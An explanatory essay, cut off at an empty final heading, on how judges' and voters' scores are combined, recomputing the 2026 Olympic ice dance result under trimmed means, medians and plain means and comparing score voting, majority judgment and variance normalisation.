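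In Paris, Spurrier simply added up the marks. The International Skating Union (ISU), which runs the sport, drops the highest and lowest mark for each item the judges score to guard against a judge who is far from the rest, but this gave almost no protection in Milan.

### From nine marks to a total

Three technical officials identify each element a couple performs, such as a lift or a spin, and its level of difficulty. If they disagree, the majority decides. Each element has a base value in points that depends on its level. The judges grade how well the couple performed the element, from −5 to +5. The ISU converts each grade into points, drops the highest and the lowest, averages the other seven and adds the result to the base value.

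The ISU's *Judges Details per Skater* (2026) lists every mark for the free dance, and a sheet of the same name does so for the rhythm dance. In the free dance, the French couple's twizzles (fast travelling turns on one foot) had a base value of 6.47. The nine judges gave them grades of 3, 2, 3, 0, 2, 2, 3, 4 and 4. Without the 0 and one of the 4s, the average is about 2.7. Each grade was worth about 0.73 points, so the grades added 1.97 and the element scored 8.44.

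Each judge also marks three components (composition, presentation and skating skills) on a scale up to 10, in steps of 0.25. The ISU trims these marks in the same way and multiplies them by 2 in the free dance and by 1.33 in the rhythm dance. The final total is the sum of the element and component scores from both dances, minus any deductions. Neither of the top two couples had a deduction.

One grade is worth 0.48 points in a single lift and 1.5 points in the rhythm dance's choreographic sequence, so a judge who marks a couple one grade lower reduces their score about three times as much in the sequence as in the lift.

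More than half of the 1.43-point margin came from a call by the technical officials rather than the judges. In the rhythm dance, the officials gave one of the French couple's step sequences level 4 and the Americans' level 3, which made the French couple's base value 0.75 points higher. In the free dance, both couples had a base value of 46.79.

### One stray mark in nine

Suppose nine judges mark a couple's composition 8.00, 8.25, 8.25, 8.50, 8.50, 8.50, 8.75, 8.75 and 9.00. The mean, the trimmed mean and the median are all 8.50. The table shows what happens when one of the judges who gave an 8.50 changes that mark, and then when a second does the same.

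| Change | Mean | Trimmed mean | Median |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 8.50 | 8.50 | 8.50 |
| One judge gives 8.00 | 8.44 | 8.43 | 8.50 |
| One judge gives 0.25 | 7.58 | 8.43 | 8.50 |
| Two judges give 0.25 | 6.67 | 7.25 | 8.25 |

One absurd mark of 0.25 lowers the couple's plain mean by almost a full point but their trimmed mean by 0.07. An ordinary mark of 8.00 would also lower the trimmed mean by 0.07, slightly more than it would lower the plain mean.

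Trimming limits how far one judge can pull a mark, but it doesn't reduce the pull of a judge who leans the same way on every mark and always stays within the range of the other eight judges' marks. The trimmed mean drops the highest and lowest of the nine marks and averages the other seven. A mark within the range of the other eight therefore has a weight of one seventh, compared with one ninth in a plain mean. A mark outside that range has the same effect as one at its edge.

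The median limits a single judge's influence more than trimming does. The ninth judge can move it only between the fourth and fifth of the other eight marks, which are often equal. Trimming is weak against two judges who act together, as the last row of the table shows, because it removes only one of their two low marks and counts the other in full.

### Where the French judge's marks lay

The ISU's sheets list the judges by number instead of by name. The value of each grade, and therefore each judge's total, can be worked out from the sheets. Only judge 1 in the free dance has marks that add up to 137.45 and 129.74.

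| Free dance judge | French couple | American couple | French lead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (Dabouis) | 137.45 | 129.74 | 7.71 |
| 2 | 134.19 | 134.88 | −0.69 |
| 3 | 137.03 | 132.75 | 4.28 |
| 4 | 130.94 | 130.97 | −0.03 |
| 5 | 133.57 | 137.67 | −4.10 |
| 6 | 136.49 | 135.47 | 1.02 |
| 7 | 134.40 | 135.75 | −1.35 |
| 8 | 133.26 | 136.95 | −3.69 |
| 9 | 138.49 | 135.23 | 3.26 |
| **Official result** | 135.64 | 134.67 | 0.97 |

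Judge 4 was severe with both couples, which favored neither. Dabouis was generous to the French couple and severe with the other. Still, her total for the French couple wasn't unusual. Judge 9 gave them more, and Dabouis's grade matched the panel's median on all nine elements.

Most of her lean comes from her marks for the Americans. On seven of their nine elements, her grade was one below the median and the lowest on the panel, and each time at least one other judge had given the same grade. When the ISU dropped one of the lowest grades, another equal grade still counted. On the step sequence, the judges gave three 3s and six 4s, and the average of the seven grades that counted included two 3s.

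Dabouis gave the two couples 24 marks in the free dance. Only one, a 9.50 for the Americans' presentation, was outside the range of the other judges' marks. In the rhythm dance, where she was judge 5, none of her 16 marks was outside that range, though she again gave the French couple the largest lead on the panel, 93.34 to about 87.60. Trimming therefore pulled only one of her 40 marks back into the other judges' range, by a quarter of a point.

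### Recomputing the gold medal

| Method | French lead, free dance | French lead, rhythm dance | French lead, total | Gold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Official trimmed means | 0.97 | 0.46 | 1.43 | France |
| Plain means | 0.71 | 0.26 | 0.97 | France |
| Median of each mark | −0.22 | −1.08 | −1.30 | United States |
| Trimmed means without Dabouis | −0.08 | −0.44 | −0.52 | United States |
| Plain means without Dabouis | −0.16 | −0.43 | −0.59 | United States |

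The Associated Press was right only if Dabouis's marks are removed from both dances. Her free dance marks got most of the attention, but the French couple still wins by 0.38 if only those are removed. If only her rhythm dance marks are removed, they win by 0.53. These calculations average the middle six of the remaining eight judges' marks.

Removing Dabouis's scores changes the margin by 1.95 points under the ISU's method and by 1.56 points under plain means, so the trimming increased her influence on this result.

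Medians give the gold to the Americans even with Dabouis on the panel, but the win isn't very secure. A median ignores extreme judges but can be very sensitive to the one in the middle. On three of the Americans' elements in the free dance, five judges gave a 5 and four gave a 4, so the median was 5. If one of the five had given a 4 instead, the median would have dropped a whole grade, lowering the score by 0.83 points on two of these elements and 0.96 on the third. The same change moves the trimmed mean by about a seventh as much. Two such changes would have been enough to give the gold back to France.

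Counting the judges who preferred each couple gives a tie, with nine votes each across the two dances. Five of the nine judges preferred the Americans in the free dance, and five preferred the French in the rhythm dance. As Olympedia notes, total points decided the event, not the number of judges on each side.

As in Paris, the margin is small compared with the disagreement among the judges. If the nine judges are a sample of possible judges, the French lead of 0.97 on plain means has a standard error of about 1.7. According to *Results Book FSK* (2026), the event's official handbook, officials did in fact draw the nine judges for the first dance from a larger pool of 13, and they did so 45 minutes before the start. A different draw could easily have produced a different champion, whether or not any judge was biased.

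### Ranks, until 2004

The ISU used to combine ranks instead of points. Under the 6.0 system, each judge gave two marks of up to 6.0, which only determined how that judge ranked the skaters. The judges' rankings decided the places in each part of the competition. In singles, officials multiplied the place in the short program by 0.5 and added the place in the free skate, and the skater with the lowest sum won.

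This made rank reversals possible, as with the Borda count in Paris. With one skater left in the women's event at the 2002 Olympics in Salt Lake City, Michelle Kwan was first in the short program and second in the free skate, and led with 0.5 + 2 = 2.5. Sarah Hughes was fourth in the short program and first in the free skate, which gave her 2 + 1 = 3. Then Irina Slutskaya took second place in the free skate. This moved Kwan down to third there and raised her sum to 3.5, so Hughes passed her although neither had skated again. Slutskaya also had 3, and Hughes won the tie because she had won the free skate.

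The 6.0 system ended because of a different event at the same Games. In the pairs competition, a Russian couple beat the Canadians Jamie Salé and David Pelletier by five judges to four. Only the order in which each judge ranked the couples counted, so one judge's vote decided the gold medal. After allegations of vote-swapping, the ISU found the French judge, Marie-Reine Le Gougne, guilty of misconduct and suspended her. The Canadians got gold medals too, and the Russians kept theirs. Two years later, according to Newsday, the ISU replaced the system with the present one, which adds up element scores and component marks.

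The change removed the reversals. A couple's points in Milan didn't depend on who skated later, except where judges marked with later skaters in mind. It's less clear that the change protected the result from a single judge. Under the old principle, the French couple would have won the rhythm dance and the Americans the free dance, both by five judges to four. The free dance counted for more, so the Americans would have won overall. Dabouis would have counted as one vote for France in each dance, however large her margin. But ranking the couples would have discarded the margins of judges 3 and 9 as well, who also preferred the French couple by several points. Judge 4, who preferred the Americans by 0.03 points, would have cast the deciding vote in the free dance.

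### National bias

Dabouis's scores fit a known pattern in which judges score athletes from their own countries higher than the other judges on the panel do. The economist Eric Zitzewitz documented it in *Nationalism in Winter Sports Judging and Its Lessons for Organizational Decision Making* (2006). He also found that ski jumping judges partly offset each other's bias, while figure skating judges seemed to trade votes.

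After 2002 the ISU stopped revealing which judge had given which mark, hoping that judges would find it hard to sell votes if they couldn't prove how they had voted. Zitzewitz found in a 2014 article that the advantage of having a judge from one's own country rose slightly after this reform. Hiding the names also kept outsiders from seeing the bias. The ISU later began publishing judges' names with their scores, which made the calculations about Milan possible.

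Simply comparing a judge's marks with the panel's can mislead, though, because a judge can help a couple by marking down its rivals. Dabouis's free dance total was 1.8 points above the official score for the French champions and 1.9 above it for the other French couple, who finished eighth. Neither gap stands out, because her total for the Lithuanians, who finished sixth, was 2.8 points above the official score. But her total was 4.9 points below the official score for the Americans and 5.2 below it for the Canadians, who won bronze. A test based only on judges' marks for their own country's skaters would have missed most of the 7.71 points.

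We can't tell from the marks why she scored this way. She may have thought the French couple much better, and judges 3 and 9 also had them well ahead. Newsday reports that at the Grand Prix Final in December 2025 she had the Americans only narrowly ahead in the free dance, although the French couple had two deductions, including one for a bad fall. This adds a little to the suspicion, but the evidence still comes from only two competitions.

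Osório (2020), in *Performance Evaluation*, proposes a scoring method that can be used without knowing a judge's motive. A judge's score gets less weight the further it is from the panel's mean, or from what the judge's past scoring style would predict. At one extreme, the formula gives the plain mean, and at the other it drops the most distant score. Osório applied the method to the diving scores from the 2000 Olympics.

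A simplified version of the method, which uses only the squared distance of each judge's total from the panel's mean, cuts Dabouis's weight in the Americans' free dance score in Milan from 11.1% to 7.8%. The French couple still wins, by about 0.9 points. The correction is small because several other judges were also far from the mean. Including the part of the method that uses each judge's past style might reduce her weight further, since it would compare Dabouis with her own history. But if a judge has always leaned towards the same couple, that comparison wouldn't show the lean as unusual.

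Osório also argues that if a scoring method discounts scores far from the rest of the panel's, a judge who wants to change the result has to give more extreme scores. These are easier to spot, so the method works best when the scores are public. Osório adds that bias can be hard to find even then. A judge can mark a favourite down in an early round, when the athlete is sure to qualify anyway, and mark the same athlete up when medals are at stake, so that the average over both rounds looks fair.

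### The ISU's defence and the June congress

The ISU told the Associated Press that a range of scores is normal in any panel, that it uses several mechanisms to mitigate the variation, and that it had "full confidence in the scores given". By the Friday after the event, more than 10,000 people had signed a petition for an investigation.

The first part of the defence is fair. Judges 3 and 5 were more than eight points apart on the same two couples, and nobody accused either of them. The second part is weaker. Trimming is the only safeguard that can change the result, and it hardly affected the marks in question. Afterwards, software flags unusual scores, a commission reviews them, and the ISU can sanction a judge for repeated errors, but none of this changes a medal. The ISU's *Junior Ice Dance* panel list for an event in the 2026–27 season includes Dabouis among the nine judges.

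At its June 2026 congress in Tenerife, the ISU did not change how nine marks are combined into a score, and its president, Jae Youl Kim, said that no major structural changes would come before 2030. *ISU Congress 2026* (Slater, 2026) reports that any reforms for the next Olympic cycle are to be ready by 2028. The ISU did announce a new system for rating judges. The company Maelstrom has analysed three seasons of scores, from 84 competitions and more than 500 judges, for accuracy, consistency and fairness. From the 2026–27 season the ISU will use the resulting rankings to choose judges for the World Championships, and it plans to extend this to other major events. Bates, the silver medallist, will also have a say in these matters as the newly elected chair of the ISU's athletes' commission (ISU, 2026).

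Rating judges over many competitions makes sense, because a bias that looks like taste in one competition is much easier to recognise over three seasons. But if accuracy means closeness to the panel's average, the ratings will also penalise a judge who is alone and right, and reward judges for guessing the others' marks. Jungmin Lee's *Outlier Aversion in Subjective Evaluation* (2008), a study of the world championships, found signs that skating judges already avoid standing out. Such judges would agree more closely, but their marks would hold less independent information, so averaging nine of them would remove less error.

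## Elections decided by summed scores: voters who choose how much of the scale to use

The ISU can flag a skating judge's odd marks, publish the judge's name and impose sanctions. An election has no such checks, because ballots are secret and nobody can insist that a candidate deserved a 6 instead of a 0. Every voter also has a stake in the result, and if summed scores decide the winner, a voter who wants more influence can choose a wider spread of scores.

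In *score voting*, each voter gives every candidate a number on a fixed scale, such as 0 to 5 or 0 to 100, and the candidate with the highest total wins. Many supporters call it range voting, and French researchers call it evaluative voting. *Approval voting* is the special case with only two scores, 0 and 1, so voters in effect tick as many candidates as they like.

The scale needs a top and a bottom, because otherwise one voter could give a favourite a million points and decide the election alone. Macé (2015) points out in *Voting with Evaluations* that these limits prevent any single voter from dictating the result.

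### Fifty-one voters against forty-nine

An example in Electowiki's *Score voting*, a page on a wiki about voting methods, has 100 voters and two candidates.

| Voters | Score for A | Score for B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 51 | 100 | 90 |
| 49 | 0 | 100 |
| Mean | 51 | 94.9 |

B wins easily, although 51 of the 100 voters prefer A. Each of the 49 who prefer B scores the candidates 100 points apart, and each of the 51 scores them 10 points apart, so one voter in the minority cancels out ten in the majority. Supporters of score voting think this is the right result, because the 51 like B almost as much as A, while the 49 would lose far more if A won.

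The 51 can still get A elected if they all give B a 0 instead of a 90, which lowers B's mean to 49 against A's 51. Any score up to 3 would be low enough. Almost all of them have to do this, because if 48 cut B to 0 and the other three stay at 90, B still wins by 5,170 points to 5,100.

Once both sides use the whole scale, the election is an ordinary majority vote, as it would be under range normalisation. The scores no longer show that the 51 would have been nearly as happy with B. We can't tell from the original table whether the 49 thought A was worthless or had already exaggerated.

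### The most effective ballot

A single ballot can change who wins only if two candidates are nearly tied for first place. In a close race between A and B, a ballot shifts the difference between their totals by the gap between the scores it gives them, so a voter has the most effect by giving one the highest score and the other the lowest.

With three candidates, the voter must decide how to score the middle one. Suppose the scale runs from 0 to 10 and the voter values A at 10, B at 6 and C at 0. A should get 10 and C should get 0. A point for B could make B win instead of C, a gain of 6 for the voter, or instead of A, a loss of 4. If B is equally likely to be tied with A or with C, the expected gain is larger than the expected loss, and B should get 10. If a tie with A is twice as likely, the expected loss is 8 for every 6 gained, and B should get 0. Whatever the odds, at least one of these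 extreme scores is as good for the voter as an honest 6.

In general, the value of one more point for candidate i is

Σ pᵢⱼ(uᵢ − uⱼ), summed over the other candidates j,

where pᵢⱼ is the chance of a tie for first between i and j, and u is how much the voter values each candidate. In a large election, one voter's scores barely affect these chances, so the tenth point is worth as much as the first. If the sum is positive, the candidate should get the top score, and if it is negative, the bottom one.

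Electowiki's claim that a voter never has a reason to score a worse candidate above a better one holds under the formula for three candidates, but not always for four. If a voter values four candidates at 10, 6, 5 and 0 and expects a tie either between the first two or between the last two, the best ballot gives the second candidate 0 and the third 10.

Nuñez and Laslier (2014), in *Preference intensity representation*, proved a formal version of the argument for using the ends of the scale. They call a ballot extremal if it is neither equivalent to abstaining nor a mixture of other ballots. On a scale from 0 to 10, a ballot that gives B a 5 is a mixture, because two like-minded voters who give B a 10 and a 0 add the same total as two who each give B a 5. On any scale, the extremal ballots are those that use only the top and bottom scores, with at least one of each.

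By the theorem, two voting rules that add up points are strategically equivalent in large elections if they have the same extremal ballots, apart from a change of unit. That is, every equilibrium (a situation in which no voter could do better by changing ballots) under one rule has a counterpart under the other with the same likely winners. Score voting from 0 to 2, 0 to 20 or 0 to 100 is therefore equivalent to approval voting if all voters are strategic. Likewise, letting voters divide a fixed budget of points among the candidates is equivalent to giving each voter a single vote.

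The theorem doesn't carry over to small electorates, where one voter's scores can change which ties are likely. Nuñez and Laslier constructed an election with seven voters, three candidates, a scale from 0 to 2 and ties broken by lot. One voter values A at 0, B at 6 and C at 1, and gives B a 2. A then has 6 points, B has 4, 5 or 6 with equal probability, and C has 5 plus whatever this voter adds. If the voter gives C a 2, C wins outright, which is worth 1 to the voter. If the voter gives C a 0, A wins unless B ties with it, which is also worth 1 on average. If the voter gives C a 1, C ties with A and sometimes with B too, which is worth 1.11 on average. A panel of nine judges is closer in size to this election than to a national one, so even a judge who scores strategically may sometimes do best with a middle score.

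A mixture of strategic and sincere voters may be a bigger problem than an electorate of only strategic ones. If the only scores are 0 and 1, all voters who score two candidates differently have the same influence on the race between them. On a scale from 0 to 20, a sincere voter who gives two candidates 14 and 11 has less than a sixth of the influence on that race of a voter who gives them 20 and 0. The longer scale lets sincere voters express their opinions in more detail, but it also lets strategic voters outweigh them.

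### What French voters did with the scales

On 22 April 2012, in the first round of the French presidential election, voters at five polling stations could take part in an experiment after casting their official ballots, and 2,340 of the 4,319 invited did so. Each participant filled in an approval ballot for the ten candidates and a score ballot whose scale varied by station. The scale was 0, 1, 2 at one station in Saint-Étienne; −1, 0, 1 at two stations in Louvigny, near Caen; and 0 to 20, the scale French schools use for marking, at two stations in Strasbourg.

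The volunteers leaned left. To correct for this, Baujard, Gavrel and colleagues (2017), in *How voters use grade scales in evaluative voting*, used only the 1,294 participants who had reported their official vote and weighted their ballots to match the national result. These are the candidates' places after the weighting:

| Candidate | Approval | 0, 1, 2 | −1, 0, 1 | 0 to 20 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
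| Hollande | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sarkozy | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Bayrou | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Mélenchon | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Le Pen | 5 | 5 | 8 | 6 |
| Joly | 6 | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| Poutou | 7 | 7 | 6 | 7 |
| Dupont-Aignan | 8 | 8 | 7 | 9 |
| Arthaud | 9 | 9 | 9 | 8 |
| Cheminade | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

François Hollande, who won the real election, came first on every scale. Marine Le Pen, who came third in the official first round, finished between fifth and eighth, depending on the scale. *Who's favored by evaluative voting?*, an earlier paper on the experiment, concluded that France's two-round system favors "exclusive" candidates, who arouse strong feelings, while summed scores favor "inclusive" ones, who have some support from a large part of the electorate.

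Le Pen fell to eighth because of the labels on the scale. Voters scored candidates an average of 0.56 on the scale 0, 1 and 2, and 0.82 on the scale −1, 0 and 1 after adding 1 to each score to make the two comparable. If voters had only shifted every score down by 1, the order of the totals should have stayed the same.

Part of the difference came from blanks, which counted as 0, the lowest score on the 0, 1, 2 scale and the middle score on the −1, 0, 1 scale. But voters also gave the top score more often on the −1, 0, 1 scale. The Green candidate, Eva Joly, got it from 20% of voters on that scale and from 8% on the other. With −1, 0, 1, about 73% of voters gave the top score to every candidate they had approved. With 0, 1, 2, most voters gave at least one approved candidate the middle score. Voters seem to have felt that supporting a candidate meant giving a positive number, and the −1,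 0, 1 scale has only one.

Many voters were also reluctant to give a −1 to a candidate they didn't know or merely didn't support. Le Pen's opponents had no such reluctance, and 57% of voters gave her the lowest score. Her average hardly changed, while the averages of all the minor candidates rose by at least 80%. Baujard and colleagues calculated that she would have passed all the minor candidates only if the top score had been worth at least 7.5 points instead of 1.

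The scale's length seemed to matter less than its labels. When the researchers sorted the marks from 0 to 20 into three equal bands, 60% fell in the lowest, 23% in the middle and 17% in the highest, almost exactly the shares for 0, 1 and 2 on the short scale. Still, three pairs of neighbouring candidates changed places, and Le Pen's share of top marks was 19%, against 27% on the short scale. Her change wasn't statistically significant, but the researchers could easily have missed a real one because so few of her voters took part. Each of her voters in Strasbourg had a weight of 4.67, which means they made up under 4% of the participants there.

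The marks on the 0-to-20 scale don't look like those of strategic voters. About 42% were 0s, including some blanks, but only 3% were 20s, and more than half lay in between. Two-thirds were multiples of 5. About 9% of these voters scored a candidate they had approved below one they hadn't, compared with fewer than 4% on the short scales. A sincere voter may also leave most of the scale unused, for example because they think none of the ten candidates deserves a good mark. Such a ballot has little influence on the totals.

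This is only moderate evidence about a real election by summed scores, because the experimental ballots didn't affect any result. The researchers asked people to vote as they would in a real election, but admit they can't prove that people did. Macé takes the intermediate scores as support for the theory of expressive voting, in which people vote mainly to state an opinion.

The 2012 experiment used a different scale in each town. In the 2017 presidential election, the researchers instead assigned the scales at random within each polling station, and they counted blanks as the lowest score on every scale. *Some regrettable grading scale effects under different versions of evaluative voting* (Baujard, Igersheim and Lebon, 2020) describes the results. In Strasbourg, 1,016 voters took part, with between 236 and 282 on each of four scales. In the table, scores from the scales that include a negative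 number are raised by 1.

| Candidate | 0, 1, 2 | −1, 0, 1 | 0 to 3 | −1 to 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mélenchon | 1.22 | 1.21 | 1.57 | 1.79 |
| Hamon | 1.09 | 1.28 | 1.48 | 1.74 |
| Macron | 1.01 | 1.11 | 1.37 | 1.40 |
| Poutou | 0.57 | 0.74 | 0.86 | 1.07 |
| Arthaud | 0.47 | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.91 |
| Fillon | 0.31 | 0.42 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Lassalle | 0.30 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.62 |
| Dupont-Aignan | 0.27 | 0.52 | 0.44 | 0.54 |
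| Asselineau | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.26 | 0.48 |
| Le Pen | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.30 | 0.23 |
| Cheminade | 0.14 | 0.37 | 0.25 | 0.49 |

These are raw averages from one left-leaning group of volunteers, so they are weak evidence about France as a whole, but the random allocation makes the columns comparable. The negative number raised the scores of all six minor candidates, and the increases were statistically significant except for Dupont-Aignan's on the four-point scale. Le Pen's scores didn't change significantly. This time blanks couldn't have caused the difference, so the reluctance to give a −1 seems real.

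With three scores, the winner changed from Jean-Luc Mélenchon to Benoît Hamon when the scale included a negative number. That could easily be luck, since the gaps between the two candidates were small and each scale had a different group of about 250 voters. With four scores, Mélenchon won with or without a negative number.

At two stations in Hérouville-Saint-Clair, near Caen, another 661 voters used a scale from 0 to 3 or from 0 to 5. Baujard and colleagues found signs that the longer scale helps little-known candidates at the expense of polarising ones and gives less weight to voters who don't vote strategically. Voters say they like longer scales and negative numbers because they can express more, but the researchers think this has to be weighed against the advantage for minor candidates and the unequal weight of votes.

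### Which conditions single out the sum

Other research assumes that voters score sincerely and concerns why their scores should be added rather than combined in some other way. Its central condition is *reinforcement*, which requires that if two separate groups of voters both rank A over B, the combined group does too. It would be odd for A to beat B at every polling station but lose to B overall.

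Sums always satisfy reinforcement, because if A's total is higher than B's in each of two groups, it is also higher when the groups are combined. Means satisfy it too, as long as nobody leaves a candidate blank.

More surprisingly, only sums satisfy it when a few mild conditions are added. As Macé recounts, John Smith (1973) and Peyton Young (1975) developed this theory for ballots that rank the candidates, and Roger Myerson (1995) extended it to other kinds of ballot. Marcus Pivato proved a version for ballots of any kind in 2013.

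The proofs are geometric. They represent an electorate by the number of voters who cast each possible ballot, so merging two electorates adds their counts. Reinforcement requires that merging two electorates in which A beats B produces another in which A beats B, so these electorates form a region that merging can't leave. The same is true of the electorates in which B beats A. A flat boundary separates the two regions, and it corresponds to a rule that gives each kind of ballot a fixed number of points for or against A and adds them up.

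Reinforcement doesn't determine what the points should be. Plurality voting, the Borda count, approval voting and score voting all satisfy it, and so would adding up the squares of the scores. Macé finds conditions that narrow the choice for a fixed group of voters. He starts with separability, a weaker condition than reinforcement, which requires that a voter who gives A and B the same score not affect which of them ranks higher. If a separable rule also treats all voters alike, rewards higher scores and doesn't jump when scores change slightly, it must add up some increasing function of the scores.

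Two further conditions leave adding the scores themselves as the only method. If two candidates are tied, they must stay tied when every score shrinks in the same proportion, and also when every score is flipped, so that a 7 out of 10 becomes a 3. Adding the squares of the scores fails the second condition. With two voters, scores of 5 and 5 tie with scores of 7 and 1, because the squares in each pair add up to 50. After flipping, the first candidate still has 50, but the second has scores of 3 and 9, whose squares add up to 90.

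For scales with a limited number of grades, Macé needs only two conditions. One is that higher grades help a candidate. The other, called compensation, is that the result stays the same when one voter raises a candidate by one grade and another lowers that candidate by one grade.

Compensation is a strong assumption because it treats the step from −1 to 0 as equal to the step from 0 to 1, and the French voters plainly didn't see them as equal. It also treats one voter's step as equal to another's, however much of the scale each uses. So the theorems support adding scores that already share a unit, but they are no evidence that voters' or judges' scores do.

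### Majority judgment

The mathematicians Michel Balinski and Rida Laraki would replace the sum with the median. In their system, *majority judgment*, voters grade each candidate in words, from "Excellent" down to "To Reject", and the candidate with the highest median grade wins. If the number of voters is even, the lower of the two middle grades counts as the median.

To break a tie, officials remove one median grade from each tied candidate's list and recompute the medians, repeating until the medians differ. In the Paris tasting, this separates the four wines that tied on a median of 14.

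| Stage | Stag's Leap | Mouton | Haut-Brion | Montrose |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Median of nine marks | 14 | 14 | 14 | 14 |
| After removing a 14 from each | 14 | 14 | 13.5 | 12 |
| After removing another 14 | 15 | 15 | | |
| After removing a 15 | 14 | 12 | | |

Stag's Leap wins, followed by Mouton, Haut-Brion and Montrose. This is the same order as Spurrier's totals.

Balinski and Laraki's main argument for the median is that it gives voters little reason to exaggerate. If a voter's honest grade for a candidate is above the median, raising it doesn't change the median, and lowering it can only move the median further from that grade. The same holds in reverse for a voter whose honest grade is below the median.

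The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with the five-judge table. Judge 3 gave A a 2, B a 0 and C a 3. If this judge changed A's grade to 1 and C's to 4, C would win on totals, 13 to 12, but none of the medians would change.

The argument assumes that voters want each candidate's final grade to match their own opinion. Most voters probably care more about who wins. B wins on medians in that table, and judge 3 likes B least. If judge 3 raises A's grade from 2 to 4, A's median also rises to 4 and A beats B. Dan Felsenthal and Moshé Machover made this objection in 2008. Exaggeration can still help a voter under medians, though less often than under sums.

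In the election with 51 voters against 49, A's median is 100 and B's is 90, so the majority's favourite wins without anyone exaggerating. The median ignores the strong feelings of the 49, so whether this is an improvement depends on whether those feelings should count. The median can also be fragile, as it was in the ice dance. If one of the 51 gave A a 0, A's median would fall from 100 to 0.

Majority judgment also violates reinforcement. Here are two groups of three voters who score A and B out of 10:

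| Group | Scores for A | Median | Scores for B | Median |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 3, 3, 3 | 3 | 2, 2, 7 | 2 |
| 2 | 3, 8, 8 | 8 | 7, 7, 7 | 7 |
| Both | 3, 3, 3, 3, 8, 8 | 3 | 2, 2, 7, 7, 7, 7 | 7 |

A wins in each group and loses when they vote together. On totals, B wins in both groups and overall.

Macé shows that a voter who has no preference between two candidates can decide which one wins. Suppose one voter grades A "Good" and B "Very Good", and another grades A "Poor" and B "Very Poor". If a third voter grades both "Excellent", B wins with a median of "Very Good" against A's "Good". If the third voter rejects both, A wins with a median of "Poor" against B's "Very Poor".

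In a slightly changed version of the example, the result is worse because the third voter makes their preferred candidate lose by voting. With only the first two voters, A wins because the lower of A's two grades is "Poor" and the lower of B's is "Very Poor". The third voter then grades A "Excellent" and B "Very Good". This raises A's median to "Good" and B's to "Very Good", so B wins.

Medians do keep a weaker form of the property. If two groups each give a candidate a median of at least "Good", the combined group will too. This may be enough for someone who mainly wants to know whether a candidate is acceptable, but not for someone who wants to know which of two candidates is better, because the order can still flip when the groups are combined.

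## The proposal to give every judge equal variance

Majority judgment gives up the sum so that voters gain less by exaggerating. Another proposal keeps the sum but first converts each judge's scores to standard scores, so that every judge's scores have the same variance. The philosophers Owen Cotton-Barratt, William MacAskill and Toby Ord argue in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* that this is the best way to give judges an equal say. A chapter of *Moral Uncertainty* (2020) draws on their article.

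Cotton-Barratt and colleagues mostly have moral theories in mind as the judges. Someone who is unsure whether utilitarianism or a duty-based ethics is right could score each option under both, multiply the scores by their credence (degree of belief) in each theory, and choose the option with the highest sum. This is like adding up a panel's scores with credences as the judges' weights, and it has the same problem, because nothing fixes how many utilitarian points equal one duty-based point. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues assume that every theory scores every option and that gaps within a theory are meaningful, so that one gap can be twice another, but they don't assume that theories share a unit. They note that economists face the same problem when they add up different people's preferences.

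### The argument for an equal say

The proposal starts from the idea that theories with equal credence should have equal influence, and a careless choice of unit can prevent this. Total utilitarianism ranks outcomes by the sum of everyone's welfare, and average utilitarianism ranks them by the mean. If the two theories are scaled to agree on the value of options in a world with one person, total utilitarianism determines almost every real decision, because its stakes grow with the billions of people alive. If they are scaled to agree in worlds with 10¹⁰⁰ people, average utilitarianism determines almost every decision. In both cases, the decision-maker's credences in the two theories hardly affect the result.

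One objection is that theories, unlike people, can't be treated unfairly, so a theory with low stakes should count for less. The three philosophers disagree about whether equal say has any bearing on how theories really compare. They still think it is a good guide for someone who wants to stop a theory with tiny credence and enormous stakes from settling every decision, or who thinks there is no fact about how the theories compare.

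Range normalisation can still give judges unequal influence, because it uses only each judge's highest and lowest scores. Suppose two judges score ten items from 0 to 10. The first gives five 0s and five 10s, and the second gives one 0, one 10 and eight 5s. Range normalisation rescales both sets of scores in the same way, although their variances are 25 and 5. If the two sets are uncorrelated, the first judge has an effective weight of 83% and the second 17%. With standard scores, each has 50%.

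The imbalance can be extreme among moral theories. In the philosophers' example, Sophie has 1% credence in an absolutist theory that forbids lying and 99% credence in a utilitarianism whose best and worst outcomes are ten billion happy lives and ten billion lives of agony. A murderer is at her door, and a lie would save her family. Under range normalisation, the lie is as bad on the absolutist theory as ten billion lives of agony are on the utilitarian one, so she should tell the truth, even if her credence in the absolutist theory is only 0.000001%.

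Their first formal argument measures a judge's say by distance. A judge who gives every item the same score doesn't affect the ranking, so a judge has more say the further their scores lie from a flat row. With n items, a row of scores x₁, …, xₙ is a point in n-dimensional space. The nearest flat row has the judge's mean m in every place, and the straight-line distance to it is

√[(x₁ − m)² + … + (xₙ − m)²] = √n × the judge's standard deviation.

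If all the judges score the same items, those whose scores are equally far from flat have equal standard deviations. This does not hold when judges score different numbers of items: a judge of 16 items would need half the standard deviation of a judge of 4 to be equally far from flat.

The conclusion depends on how one measures distance. If distance is the sum of the absolute differences, the nearest flat row is at the judge's median, and equal say means an equal average absolute deviation from the median. If distance is the largest single difference, equal say means an equal range. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues prefer straight-line distance because it treats every direction alike, but they concede that this reason isn't conclusive. Their case against range normalisation therefore rests more on examples like Sophie's than on the geometry.

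Their other formal argument uses the idea of voting power. Suppose a panel gives one judge a little more weight, and we know nothing about how the other judges' scores add up. The extra weight can swap two items only if they were almost tied, and the chance of a swap is proportional to the gap between this judge's scores for them. The judge's gain from a swap is also proportional to that gap, so the expected gain is proportional to the gap squared. Averaged over all pairs of items, the squared gap is twice the variance, so judges with equal variances expect to gain equally from a little extra weight. If we count only the chance of a swap and not the size of the gain, judges have equal say when their average gaps are equal, rather than their variances.

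The proof assumes that the other judges' scores are as likely to favour one item as another, that near-ties are possible for every pair, and that an item's chance of being on the list doesn't depend on which other items are there. Real juries don't fit these assumptions well, because judges who see the same wine or dance tend to agree. As the five-judge table showed, judges with equal standard deviations can then have very different effective weights. Equal variance gives judges equal influence only from the viewpoint of someone who doesn't yet know how the others scored.

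### Standard-score voting

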